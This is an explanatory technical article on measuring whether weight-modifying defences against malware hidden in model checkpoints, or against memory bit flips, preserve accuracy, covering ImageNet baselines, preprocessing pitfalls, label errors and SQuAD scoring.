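# How to test whether a defence that changes a model's weights keeps its accuracy: ImageNet classifiers and small language models on SQuAD

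## What these defences change and what has to be measured

A neural network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Most users download a checkpoint, the file of trained weights, from a public hub such as Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub, because training the model again would cost far more than they can spend. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can hide malicious software in a model's weights while leaving its answers almost unchanged. One defence is to change the weights enough to destroy anything hidden there, but too little to harm the model. Any change that a defence makes to the weights is a weight modification. People who propose one usually report that the model stays about as accurate as before, a claim that can be checked by measuring its accuracy before and after the change.

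### Cleaning every file

A user might download ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, or a language model with about a billion weights, and run a cleaning program on the file before opening it. The program cleans every file without checking whether it contains anything harmful. Dubin (2023), in *Disarming Attacks Inside Neural Network Models*, took this policy from document security, where some organisations rebuild every incoming office or PDF file whether or not a scanner has flagged it. He argued for treating models the same way because nobody has a definitive test for a compromised model and detection tools miss attacks. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that a defender cannot rely on detection and advise cleaning models from untrusted sources pre-emptively.

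Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) write in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* that cleaning has to be "applied indiscriminately to all checkpoints" to be an effective security measure, and must therefore preserve the network's performance. If one file in a thousand is infected, 999 users in a thousand gain nothing from cleaning but still lose whatever accuracy it removes. For a classifier that labels a million photographs, a drop of 0.5 percentage points (pp) in accuracy means 5,000 more wrong labels. The relevant figure for most users is therefore the accuracy loss on an uninfected checkpoint, which Dubin measured separately from the loss on infected ones.

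A hub or a publisher can also run the cleaning step. *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who cleans the file before publication and has no access to the training data. Without that data, the defender can do little to repair lost accuracy. A user who receives only the cleaned file cannot measure a baseline, which is the unmodified checkpoint's score with the same code and examples.

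### How a file stores a weight

A network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Training sets a model's weights and biases. In *NeuPerm*, Gilkarov and Dubin (2025) count about 25 million of these numbers in ResNet50, 133 million in the older image classifier VGG11, and 1.5 billion in the language model Llama-3.2-1B.

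The usual format for a weight in an image classifier is the 32-bit float. One bit holds the sign, eight bits hold an exponent and the remaining 23 hold a fraction. For ordinary values the number they represent is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction / 2²³)

In 32-bit format, the weight −0.15625, which equals −1.25 × 2⁻³, has a sign bit of 1, an exponent field of 124 (because 124 − 127 = −3) and a fraction field of a quarter of 2²³. The exponent sets the rough size of the number and the fraction fills in the detail. The low-order bits of the fraction change the value least, and flipping the last one moves a weight by at most about one part in eight million. An attacker can therefore use these bits to store data unnoticed, and a defender can erase that data with little change to the weights. Language models are often stored in 16-bit formats with only seven or ten fraction bits,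 so a result for 32-bit weights does not automatically apply to them. Foundjem and colleagues tested their defence only on 32-bit weights.

### What the models output

An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, gives each image one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer matches the label. Small changes in the weights nearly always change the scores, but they change the answer only when a different class gets the highest score, so accuracy can stay the same even when every score changes.

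A language model takes a text and gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It answers a question one token at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next, so a single changed token early in the answer can alter everything after it. In tests on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the model receives a passage and a question, and a program compares its answer with reference answers written by people. Exact match counts the answers that equal a reference, and F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference. Top-1 accuracy and the SQuAD scores both measure clean accuracy when the test data are ordinary and no attack is under way.

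### The families of weight modification

The simplest method adds random noise to the weights. The defender draws a separate number for each weight, usually from a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation controls the strength of the noise, and Gilkarov and Dubin tried values from 0.0001 to 0.1. The method is quick, needs no data and works on any architecture.

Low-order bit overwriting is more selective because it leaves the sign and exponent unchanged. Dubin replaced one, five or ten randomly selected bits per weight in the milder versions of his method. Foundjem and colleagues replaced all of the lowest 19 fraction bits with a pattern that does not depend on the original bits. Complete replacement has the advantage that it provably leaves nothing to read from those bits, whatever code an attacker used. The proof does not cover data stored elsewhere in the file.

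Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, usually those already closest to zero. Published results differ widely on how much accuracy pruning loses. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues removed half the weights of five ResNets and kept at least 97% of the original accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Gilkarov and Dubin removed 1% of the weights of ResNet50, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.8% to 55.4%. ImageNet is the harder test, but a gap that wide suggests that the two teams used different rules to choose which weights to remove.

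Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. In the 8-bit version that Dubin describes, the grid for each block of weights has 256 points spaced 2 × max|w| / 256 apart, where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block. People usually quantise models to make them smaller and faster, and an 8-bit file takes about a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one. The rounding also discards fine detail, including any data hidden in it.

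Fine-tuning trains the model further on more examples, which moves the weights away from their downloaded values. It needs data that the defender trusts and takes more time than the other methods. Foundjem and colleagues fine-tuned on 256 clean examples, which took 13.2 seconds per checkpoint, compared with 54 milliseconds for their own overwriting method. Fine-tuning can also raise accuracy, so a result of "no loss" is ambiguous because a gain from the extra training may hide a loss from disturbing the weights.

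Reordering moves the units within a layer and rearranges the next layer's weights to match. Suppose a layer has two units that compute max(0, 3x) and max(0, −x), and the output is twice the first plus five times the second. The file stores 3 and −1, then 2 and 5. Swapping the units changes this to −1 and 3, then 5 and 2. The output for any x stays the same, but an extraction program that expects the old positions reads the wrong values.

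The general argument takes one line of algebra. Write the two layers as W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and let P be a permutation matrix, which only shuffles the entries of a vector. The cleaned file holds PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ in place of W₁ and W₂. Because ReLU treats each entry separately, shuffling before it has the same effect as shuffling after it, and because PᵀP is the identity, the shuffles cancel:

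W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Real architectures limit how many weights a defender can move this way, because connections that skip over layers force some units to be reordered together. Gilkarov and Dubin moved 80% of the parameters of ResNet50 and about 60% of those of Llama-3.2-1B. Wood and Stringer moved all the parameters of a language model by applying one consistent shuffle through every layer. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues instead shuffled each layer on its own and restored the order of its outputs while the model ran, which made their ResNets 26% to 48% slower.

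Reordering is the only one of these families that aims to preserve the function exactly. Noise, overwriting, pruning and quantisation all change the function slightly and rely on the network's tolerance for small errors, while fine-tuning changes it on purpose. Even reordering is exact only in ideal arithmetic, because a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Wood and Stringer measured the effect on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The reordered model ranked the same token first as the original at 98.8% of positions in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and at 100.00% in 32-bit arithmetic. Two 8-bit quantised versions of the model agreed with the 16-bit original at 97.6% and 93.2% of positions. Even a mathematically exact method therefore has to be tested to establish what happens on a given machine.

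### Hidden data and corrupted memory

Some weight changes are instead meant to keep a running model accurate when the memory that holds its weights fails. Low voltage, ageing chips, radiation and deliberate attacks can all flip stored bits. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a real graphics card and cut the accuracy of five image classifiers, including VGG16 and ResNet50, by 56% to 80%.

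*SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) defends against such errors with an error-correcting code. It computes check bits from the most important bits of the sensitive layers, and a decoder uses them to find and reverse a limited number of errors. The check bits replace low-order bits in layers that tolerate small changes, so the file does not grow. This changes the weights, which could lower accuracy even without memory errors. The paper therefore also reports scores with no errors present. On CIFAR images, every protected checkpoint matched the unprotected 8-bit model to two decimals.

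A defence that serves one purpose won't necessarily serve the other. Reordering scrambles hidden data but leaves each number just as vulnerable to memory-cell failures. An error-correcting code repairs flipped bits but isn't designed to remove a payload that was in the file from the start. The two defences can also conflict. If check bits are stored in low-order positions, a cleaning program that overwrites those positions will erase them. A user who wants both protections would have to clean the file first and then add the check bits.

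### Protection gained and accuracy lost

For either purpose, a test has to measure both how much protection the modification provides and how much accuracy the model loses. Either goal is easy to meet alone, since leaving the file unchanged preserves accuracy and filling it with zeros removes every payload.

Gilkarov and Dubin's experiments with random noise come close to both extremes. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, ResNet50 scored 80.82% on ImageNet against a baseline of 80.84%, and the hidden data stayed as readable as before. At 0.1 the noise did destroy the hidden data in their image classifiers, but ResNet50 was then right on 0.086% of images, slightly worse than guessing among 1,000 classes. A table that listed only the accuracy of the weak setting, or only the payload removal of the strong one, would make noise look like an excellent defence. (Payload removal is a defence's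 success in making hidden data unrecoverable from the weights.)

Researchers have not settled on common units for either half of the question.

| Work | Protection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin | Whether the hidden file is still extractable | Accuracy of seven image classifiers |
| Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues | Whether the payload is corrupted | Accuracy quotient of five ResNets on CIFAR-10 |
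| Gilkarov and Dubin | Strength of the hidden signal relative to noise; below 1 counts as removed | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, F1 on SQuAD |
| Foundjem and colleagues | Share of payload bits still correct; 50% is chance | Accuracy of four language and vision models on 512 examples each |
| Wood and Stringer | Whether the payload is still extractable | Change in the language model's predicted tokens and their scores |
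| Rahaman and colleagues | Accuracy while memory errors are present | Accuracy with no errors present |

The accuracy quotient in the table is accuracy after the modification divided by accuracy before it. A classifier that drops from 76.0% to 75.5% loses 0.5 pp and has a quotient of 0.993. Rounding the quotient to two decimals is too coarse for defences whose reported losses are often below 0.1 pp, because at that baseline 0.99 could mean any loss between roughly 0.4 and 1.1 pp.

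### Why ResNet, VGG and SQuAD remain in use

VGG dates from 2014, ResNet from 2015 and SQuAD from 2016, and today's leading models are far larger and more capable. Researchers in this field still use the older models for practical reasons. Their checkpoints are public, so two teams can modify the same file. They also need little computing power, which matters when a method involves chance and a fair test has to repeat it. Gilkarov and Dubin, for example, ran each of their settings ten times. Newcomers can also check their own results against published scores. PyTorch, the software library that distributes the ResNet50 checkpoint, lists its accuracy as 80.858%, and Gilkarov and Dubin measured 80.844% on their own machine, a difference of seven images in the 50,000 of the ImageNet validation set.

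New work, including that of Rahaman and colleagues from November 2026, still uses ResNet and VGG. SQuAD is less common, although a program can score its short answers to thousands of questions without a human judge. Rahaman and colleagues instead tested their language models on text prediction and multiple-choice questions, and Wood and Stringer compared predicted tokens directly.

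## Establishing the baseline on ImageNet

An accuracy loss is the difference between two scores, so a mistake in the first score distorts the result as much as a mistake in the second. A careful tester settles the baseline before touching the weights:

1. Choose one checkpoint and write down its full name, its version and its file hash (a short code computed from the file's contents).
2. Load the image preprocessing that belongs to that checkpoint.
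3. Run the unmodified model on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.
4. Compare the result with the published top-1 accuracy and explain any gap.

The modified checkpoint then goes through the same script, with nothing changed except the weights.

Publishers usually give top-5 accuracy alongside top-1. It counts an image as right if the labelled class is anywhere among the five with the highest scores. In general,

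top-k accuracy = 100 × (images whose label is among the k highest-scoring classes) / (all images)

Top-1 is a better measure of a small drop in accuracy than top-5, because a modification that swaps a model's first and second choices can change top-1 but not top-5. Top-5 is still worth recording because it gives a second published number for the baseline to match.

With 50,000 images, each image accounts for 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. A published accuracy of 76.13% corresponds to 38,065 correct answers, and no full run can produce 76.131%. If a table reports a score that is not a multiple of 0.002, the score comes from a different number of images or from an average over several runs.

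### One name, several checkpoints

Several checkpoints share the name ResNet-50, which refers to an architecture. torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, offers two. According to PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation, the older weights reach 76.13% top-1 and 92.862% top-5 accuracy, and the newer ones reach 80.858% and 95.434%. The top-1 difference of 4.728 percentage points comes from a new training recipe. Both checkpoints have 25,557,032 parameters and come in a 97.8 MB file, so parameter count and file size don't distinguish them. Anyone who took the baseline from one checkpoint and tested the defence on the other would report a top-1 gain or loss of almost five points even if the defence had no effect.

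It is easy to load the wrong weights by mistake. According to PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the old argument `pretrained=True` loads the older weights, while `DEFAULT` loads the newer ones and may load different ones in a later version. The safe choice is the full name, such as `ResNet50_Weights.IMAGENET1K_V2`.

VGG-19 also exists in two versions, with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside the network after each convolutional layer. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg* gives these details:

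| Checkpoint | Top-1 | Top-5 | Parameters | File size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.592% | 90.382% | 138,357,544 | 527.796 MB |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 73.360% | 91.516% | 138,365,992 | 527.866 MB |
| VGG-19 | 72.376% | 90.876% | 143,667,240 | 548.051 MB |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.218% | 91.842% | 143,678,248 | 548.143 MB |

The two VGG-19 files differ in size by less than 0.02% and in accuracy by 1.842 percentage points. Their names, `vgg19-dcbb9e9d.pth` and `vgg19_bn-c79401a0.pth`, distinguish them because each contains the first characters of the file's hash. If a paper gives the file name, readers can tell which one was tested.

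### Preprocessing

A photograph can have any size, but these networks normally receive a square grid of numbers. For the older ResNet-50 weights, torchvision shrinks or enlarges the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224 × 224 square and scales the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1. It then standardises each colour channel:

x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviations 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225.

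The newer weights need images resized to 232 pixels instead of 256, with the same 224-pixel crop. The crop then covers about 97% of the image's shorter side instead of 87.5%, so the input shows more of the scene and each object is smaller. According to PyTorch, there is "no standard way" to preprocess images, because the right method depends on how the model was trained. Each set of weights therefore comes with the correct steps, which `weights.transforms()` loads. Checkpoints from other hubs often include similar settings. For example, Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg16_bn.tv_in1k* includes code that reads the resize and normalisation settings from the model's own configuration.

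Leaving out a preprocessing step can lower accuracy more than most of the defences under test do. *MLModelScope* (2020) reports that omitting the central crop changed top-1 accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 pp on the full validation set, and top-5 by 0.36 to 4.22 pp. *ML-EXray* (2021) reports that the wrong order of colour channels, the wrong normalisation scale and a rotated image also lower top-1 accuracy. The colour-order bug is common because the image library OpenCV loads pixels as blue, green, red, while most classifiers take red first. The program still runs with any of these bugs, but returns a lower score.

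The choice of image library matters even when the settings look the same. *SysNoise* (2023), a study of small differences between training and deployment software, describes a ResNet-50 trained on images that the Python library Pillow had resized with bilinear interpolation. The weights stayed fixed while the resizing method changed:

| Resizing at test time | Top-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bilinear (as in training) | 76.572% | – |
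| Pillow, bicubic | 76.512% | −0.060 pp |
| OpenCV, bilinear | 75.346% | −1.226 pp |
| OpenCV, bicubic | 74.072% | −2.500 pp |
| Pillow, nearest pixel | 72.168% | −4.404 pp |
| OpenCV, nearest pixel | 72.090% | −4.482 pp |

Pillow and OpenCV both have a resizing method named bilinear, but the model classified 613 more images correctly with Pillow's. When Pillow shrinks an image, it averages over all the pixels that a new pixel covers, whereas OpenCV's bilinear method uses only the four nearest. Neither method is correct for every model. A second ResNet-50, trained with OpenCV's version, scored higher with OpenCV (76.682%) than with Pillow (75.840%).

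The choice of JPEG decoder can also affect accuracy, because libraries take different shortcuts when they decompress a file. In another *SysNoise* experiment, a model trained on images decoded by Pillow scored 76.430% with Pillow, 76.426% with OpenCV and 75.310% with FFmpeg. The Pillow and OpenCV scores differ by only two images, so a new decoder may be harmless, but only a test can show whether it is.

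A preprocessing error may not cancel out when comparing accuracy before and after modification, even if the same error is present in both evaluations. In *SysNoise*, rounding ResNet-50 to 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 0.06 pp when everything else matched the training setup, but by 1.09 pp when added to several other mismatches. If the model only just classifies an image correctly under poor preprocessing, a small further change can make it wrong. A baseline well below the published figure can therefore make a defence look more harmful than it is.

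### Evaluation mode

PyTorch models have a training mode and an evaluation mode, and a newly built model starts in training mode. The tester has to call `model.eval()` before measuring anything. Batch normalisation shows why. For each channel of a layer it computes

z = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where γ and β are learned numbers and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In evaluation mode, the mean μ and variance σ² are fixed values stored in the checkpoint. In training mode, the program computes them afresh from whichever images are in the current batch, so the answer for one photograph depends on the others beside it. Each pass in training mode also updates the stored values, which means that the supposedly unmodified checkpoint changes during the test.

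VGG-19 without batch normalisation also needs the call. In PyTorch's source code, every VGG network has two dropout layers, which set a random half of their inputs to zero in training mode, so two runs on the same image can give different answers.

### How close a match to expect

With the right checkpoint and preprocessing, a published accuracy figure can be reproduced almost exactly. Gilkarov and Dubin's result for the newer ResNet-50 weights differed from the published figure by only seven images. *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a study of hidden malware in models, gave baselines for ten clean checkpoints. Seven match PyTorch's current figures exactly, if its two VGG networks are taken to be the versions with batch normalisation, and AlexNet is two images off. The other two, Inception and GoogLeNet, are more than 7 percentage points too low.

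As a rule of thumb, a gap of a few images is normal and can come from rounding or a different library version. A gap of several tenths of a point needs an explanation, and one of a whole point or more usually means the wrong preprocessing or the wrong file.

### Dubin's seven networks

Dubin's paper, the first to propose cleaning the weights of neural networks, shows what can happen without this check. Dubin tested random bit replacement and 8-bit rounding on seven classifiers. The scores below, in percent, are for uninfected checkpoints. The published column gives PyTorch's figures for its original weights, using the version of VGG without batch normalisation. "Inception" and "Mobilenet" in Dubin's paper appear, from their file sizes, to be Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2.

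| Network | Published | Dubin's baseline | One bit replaced | Ten bits replaced | 8-bit | All 23 fraction bits replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.374 | 75.840 | 75.840 | 75.842 | 75.840 | 4.354 |
| VGG-19 | 72.376 | 74.218 | 70.134 | 70.136 | 70.108 | 47.890 |
| VGG-16 | 71.592 | 69.858 | 69.858 | 69.858 | 69.818 | 52.680 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.294 | 70.062 | 70.082 | 70.080 | 70.086 | 0.252 |
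| ResNet-50 | 76.130 | 74.670 | 74.670 | 74.668 | 74.644 | 6.660 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.758 | 67.876 | 67.876 | 67.882 | 67.884 | 13.118 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.878 | 72.028 | 72.028 | 72.034 | 72.022 | 0.116 |

Replacing five bits gave the same scores as replacing one. Every score is a multiple of 0.002, which is consistent with a run over the full validation set.

VGG-19's accuracy falls from 74.218% to about 70.13% after every mild treatment, including one that replaces a single low-order bit per weight. This is a loss of 4.084 percentage points, or 2,042 images. Dubin called the drop abnormal but accepted it, and concluded that VGG-19 was more susceptible to cleaning than the other networks.

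The 74.218% baseline matches PyTorch's published accuracy for VGG-19 with batch normalisation, whereas PyTorch lists the plain version at 72.376%. None of Dubin's other six baselines equals a published figure. Most likely, the 74.218% did not come from the same file and script as the scores after cleaning, and most or all of the four-point loss is due to a mismatched baseline. The rest of the table supports this inference. Real damage should grow with the size of the disturbance, yet replacing ten bits reduced VGG-19's accuracy no more than replacing one, and rounding to 8 bits caused only 13 more errors. VGG-16, which has the same design with three fewer layers, lost no accuracy when Dubin replaced one bit.

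The number may have come from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues, which lists a network called "Vgg19" at 74.218% and 548.14 MB. Dubin's file sizes for this and his other networks match theirs to the hundredth of a megabyte. He may have copied the sizes, or both teams may have measured the same files, so the match doesn't show which VGG-19 he cleaned. If it was the plain version, without batch normalisation, it scored 2.2 pp below the published figure in his script, and VGG-16 scored 1.7 pp below. If both networks had batch normalisation, the gaps were 4.1 and 3.5 pp. In either case, the unmodified file would probably have scored about 70.13% in his script. Dubin released his code, so anyone could test this by running it on the two unmodified VGG-19 files.

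The three ResNets score 1.5 to 1.9 pp below PyTorch's figures. Preprocessing is a plausible cause, because ResNet-50 lost about as much in the *SysNoise* tests from a different decoder or resizing method. Inception-v3 scores 7.2 pp below PyTorch's figure. It normally takes 299-pixel images, so a 224-pixel crop for all seven networks could explain part of that gap, as could the wrong normalisation. MobileNetV2 scores 0.15 pp above the published figure for its older weights and 0.126 pp below that for its newer ones, so the table does not show which set Dubin used.

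These low baselines are less of a problem than the one for VGG-19, because the scores before and after cleaning appear to come from the same script. If so, Dubin's results for the other six networks are good. Replacing up to ten bits changed their accuracy by between −0.002 and +0.020 pp. Inception-v3 gained the most, classifying nine or ten more images correctly however many bits he replaced. As with VGG-19, a change that doesn't depend on the number of bits replaced probably has another cause, such as a slightly different setup for the baseline run.

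Rounding to 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.040 percentage points (pp) for VGG-16, 0.026 pp for ResNet-50 and 0.006 pp for MobileNetV2. ResNet-101's score did not change, while ResNet-18 gained 0.008 pp and Inception-v3 gained 0.024 pp. For VGG-19, the best available substitute for a baseline is its score after the one-bit treatment, which gives an 8-bit loss of 0.026 pp instead of 4.110 pp. PyTorch's 8-bit ResNet-50 loses more, scoring 75.92% against 76.13% for the older 32-bit weights. Researchers still disagree about how much quantisation reduces accuracy in general.

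Replacing all 23 fraction bits destroyed the accuracy of most of the networks, although it kept every weight's sign and exponent and so changed no weight by more than a factor of two. The VGG networks were the least affected. Dubin replaced bits only in convolutional layers, which contain 20.0 million of VGG-19's 143.7 million parameters but 23.5 million of ResNet-50's 25.6 million. Most of VGG-19's parameters were therefore unchanged, which may partly explain its apparent resilience.

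Dubin repeated the tests on infected copies of the networks. When the hidden data took up only low-order bits, the mild treatments again left VGG-19 at about 70.13%, and the other networks stayed within a few hundredths of a point of their uninfected baselines. When the hidden data filled the whole fraction, accuracy was already poor before cleaning, and cleaning did not restore it. ResNet-50 ended at about 3.9%. An infected checkpoint therefore needs its own score from before cleaning, so that readers can tell how much of the damage comes from the defence and how much from the attack.

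### Wrong labels

Matching the published score shows that the test setup is right, but the score itself depends on labels that are often wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the entire validation set with a team of seven trained annotators, who could consult suggestions from AI models. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be incorrect. This figure has three parts:

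- 2,763 images show one ImageNet class, but a different one from the label.
- 1,387 images show several classes, none of which is the label.
- 1,886 images, or 3.8% of the set, show no ImageNet class at all.

A third of all images contain objects from more than one class. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone.

These proportions depend on the instructions given to annotators. Earlier relabelling projects found several valid labels for between 11.0% and 21.6% of images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), a previous round by the same group, found no valid class for about 5% of images. That round covered 625 classes and left out most of the hard-to-identify wildlife. The annotators of the full set were not wildlife experts and are still checking their work, so anyone who uses the new labels should record the version.

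Such labelling errors matter a great deal for an absolute score. ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy of 80.858% is the share of images on which it agrees with the 2012 labels, which is not quite the share it recognises. Volkov and colleagues found that under the new labels, ordinary supervised classifiers gained between 0.05 and 1.2 pp, and general-purpose models that handle both images and text gained 5 to 6 pp. Part of the rise comes from more lenient scoring, which accepts any valid label.

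Wrong labels affect a before-and-after comparison much less, because both runs use the same labels. If the model gives an image the same answer before and after the defence, a wrong label affects both scores equally and cancels out of the difference. A wrong label can distort the difference only when the model's answer changes.

Suppose a modification makes a model fail on 500 images that it used to recognise correctly, a true loss of 1.00 pp. If 12% of those images have wrong labels, 60 of the failures do not affect measured accuracy because the original answers already counted as wrong, so the measured loss is 0.88 pp. Missing labels inflate the measured loss instead. If the answer to the desk photograph changes from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard", top-1 accuracy counts a new error although both answers are true. If a model has learned to repeat a common labelling mistake, a change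 to the correct class also counts as a loss.

These distortions probably don't spread evenly over the data, because a small change in the weights is most likely to flip close decisions, and images with two valid labels are likely to produce them. A simple check is to save the predicted class for every image before and after the modification, then score both lists with the original labels and again with the new ones, which needs no further runs of the model. The original labels remain necessary for matching the published baseline. The second scoring has to exclude the 1,886 images without a valid class from both lists. If the loss is 0.3 pp under one set of labels and 0.1 pp under the other, most of the apparent loss may come from images with disputed answers.

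### A test set in use since 2012

Researchers have compared models on the same 50,000 images for more than a decade and kept the designs and training recipes that scored well, so published scores may be somewhat higher than the same models would achieve on new photographs. This is again a smaller problem for a before-and-after comparison, because the checkpoint was complete before anyone modified it and both scores share most of the advantage. Modification could still remove some of the advantage. If a publisher chose the best of several training runs by validation score, the chosen checkpoint classified a few images correctly by luck, and changing its weights may make it get those images wrong.

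Tuning the defence on the validation set is a more serious problem. If a researcher tries twenty noise strengths and reports the one with the smallest accuracy loss, the selection favours the modified model over the baseline. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the strength on other images, such as part of the training set, and using the validation set once at the end. Images the checkpoint was trained on are good enough for ruling out settings that clearly break the model, though they may understate the accuracy loss on new photographs.

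ImageNetV2 offers a second test. Its makers gathered 10,000 new images with a process that closely followed the original one, and classifiers generally score well below their usual figures on it. The size of that gap is hard to interpret, partly because the new set has label errors of its own. Volkov and colleagues estimated a minimum with two AI models that tend to make different mistakes. The two agreed on an answer for 6,801 of the images, and for 11.15% of these the shared answer contradicted the label. On the original validation set, scored with the corrected labels, their shared answers were wrong only 4.74% of the time. If the models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must come from bad labels:

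(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images

At least 4.4% of ImageNetV2 would then be mislabelled, so an absolute score on it is no less affected by label errors than one on the original set, but the set can still be used to repeat a before-and-after comparison. A defence that lowers accuracy by 0.1 pp on the validation set and 1 pp on ImageNetV2 may be doing damage that isn't visible in the validation score. A modest difference between the two losses means little, though, because ImageNetV2 has fewer images, each counting for 0.01 pp, and chance therefore affects its scores more.

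### Testing on fewer images

A full validation run with ResNet-50 takes minutes on a modern graphics card, so there is seldom a good reason to publish a final result from a subset. Subsets are useful for finding bugs, ruling out settings that wreck the model, and testing slow methods that need many repeated runs. The number of images limits how small a loss the test can detect. With the 512 examples that Foundjem and colleagues used, one changed answer moves accuracy by almost 0.2 pp, so the test cannot detect a loss of 0.05 pp.

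The validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, and many programs load them class by class, so a subset made of the first 5,000 files covers only 100 classes. A better subset takes the same number of images from each class at random, for example ten, and stays fixed for every comparison. Publishing the file names lets others repeat the test. The tester should still run the unmodified model once on all 50,000 images, because the published accuracy applies only to the full set. The saved predictions from that run then supply the baseline for any subset.

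Selecting images by how well a model does on them biases the result. If a test includes only images that the unmodified model classifies correctly, its baseline accuracy is 100%, so every changed answer counts as a loss and the test can't detect errors that the modification corrects.

Choosing difficult images creates another problem, because an image that many models get wrong may have the wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a collection of 10,980 images that models tend to fail on, half of them from ImageNet. For 39% of the ImageNet images that could be matched to an earlier relabelling project, label checkers had rejected every proposed class, compared with 6% in the validation set as a whole. The paper estimates that at least about 36% of the whole collection is mislabelled. A defence tested on such a subset could break many correct answers without lowering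 the score.

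## Measuring small language models on SQuAD

A program can check an ImageNet classifier's answer directly against the label. A language model answers a SQuAD question in free text, so its score also depends on how the tester words the prompt, decides where the answer ends and compares it with the reference. Changing any of these choices can move an unmodified checkpoint's score by more than a mild defence does.

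### The task and its two versions

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, write questions about them and highlight the answers. Every answer is therefore a span, an unbroken piece of the passage. In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Other workers also answered the questions in the development and test sets, so each of those questions has at least three reference answers. Most published results use the development set, because the test answers are not public.

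The development set of version 1.1 has 10,570 questions, all with an answer in the passage. Version 2.0, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), adds questions that the passage does not answer. For example, one passage mentions a treaty of 1937 without naming it, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model asked for the treaty's name should give no answer, but the Act is a plausible wrong answer.

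The development set of version 2.0 has 11,873 questions, of which 5,945 have no answer. It has fewer answerable questions (5,928) than version 1.1, mainly because the team dropped 13 articles for which it had no unanswerable questions. Some labels are wrong here too, as the team found that 7 of the 100 "unanswerable" questions it inspected had an answer. Scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0 are not comparable, so a paper that reports a result "on SQuAD" has to name the version.

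### How the official script scores an answer

The official scoring program, *evaluate-v2.0.py*, first normalises the model's output and each reference. It converts the text to lower case and deletes punctuation, the articles "a", "an" and "the", and extra spaces. Exact match is 1 if the normalised output equals any normalised reference, and 0 otherwise.

F1 compares the words and ignores their order. If the output has *p* words, the reference has *r* words and they share *c* words, then

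precision = c / p

recall = c / r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (p + r)

The script computes F1 against every reference, keeps the highest value and averages over all N questions:

F1 score = (100 / N) × Σ max F1(output, reference)

Suppose the reference is "the Denver Broncos" and the model writes "Denver Broncos won". After normalisation, the reference has two words and the output has three, including both words from the reference. Precision is therefore 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Exact match is 0 because of the extra word, even though the output contains the correct answer.

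If the model adds *k* words to a correct answer of *n* words, F1 falls from 1 to 2n / (2n + k). Suppose that, after its weights are modified, the model adds one word to 1,057 two-word answers that it used to match exactly, a tenth of version 1.1. Exact match then falls by 10 pp, but F1 falls by only 2 pp. If these answers became completely wrong instead, both scores would fall by 10 pp. A much larger drop in exact match than in F1 therefore suggests that the wording has changed more than the content.

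People lose points in the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer to each question as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references. Measured this way, people scored only 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most mismatches arose because one answer included optional words that another left out, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough".

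The normalisation deletes only ASCII punctuation, which includes the hyphen but not the en dash. If the reference is "24–10" with an en dash and the model writes "24-10" with a hyphen, the script turns the output into "2410" but leaves the reference unchanged, so the answer gets 0 on both scores. The script also deletes decimal points, so "125" counts as a match for "12.5".

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well exact match and F1 agree with human judgement in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They hand-labelled 1,288 answers that eight language models gave on four datasets similar to SQuAD. The correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for a large language model acting as judge. The prompt told the models to reason before answering, which probably encourages longer answers than a SQuAD prompt does, so exact match and F1 may agree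 with human judgement more closely on SQuAD.

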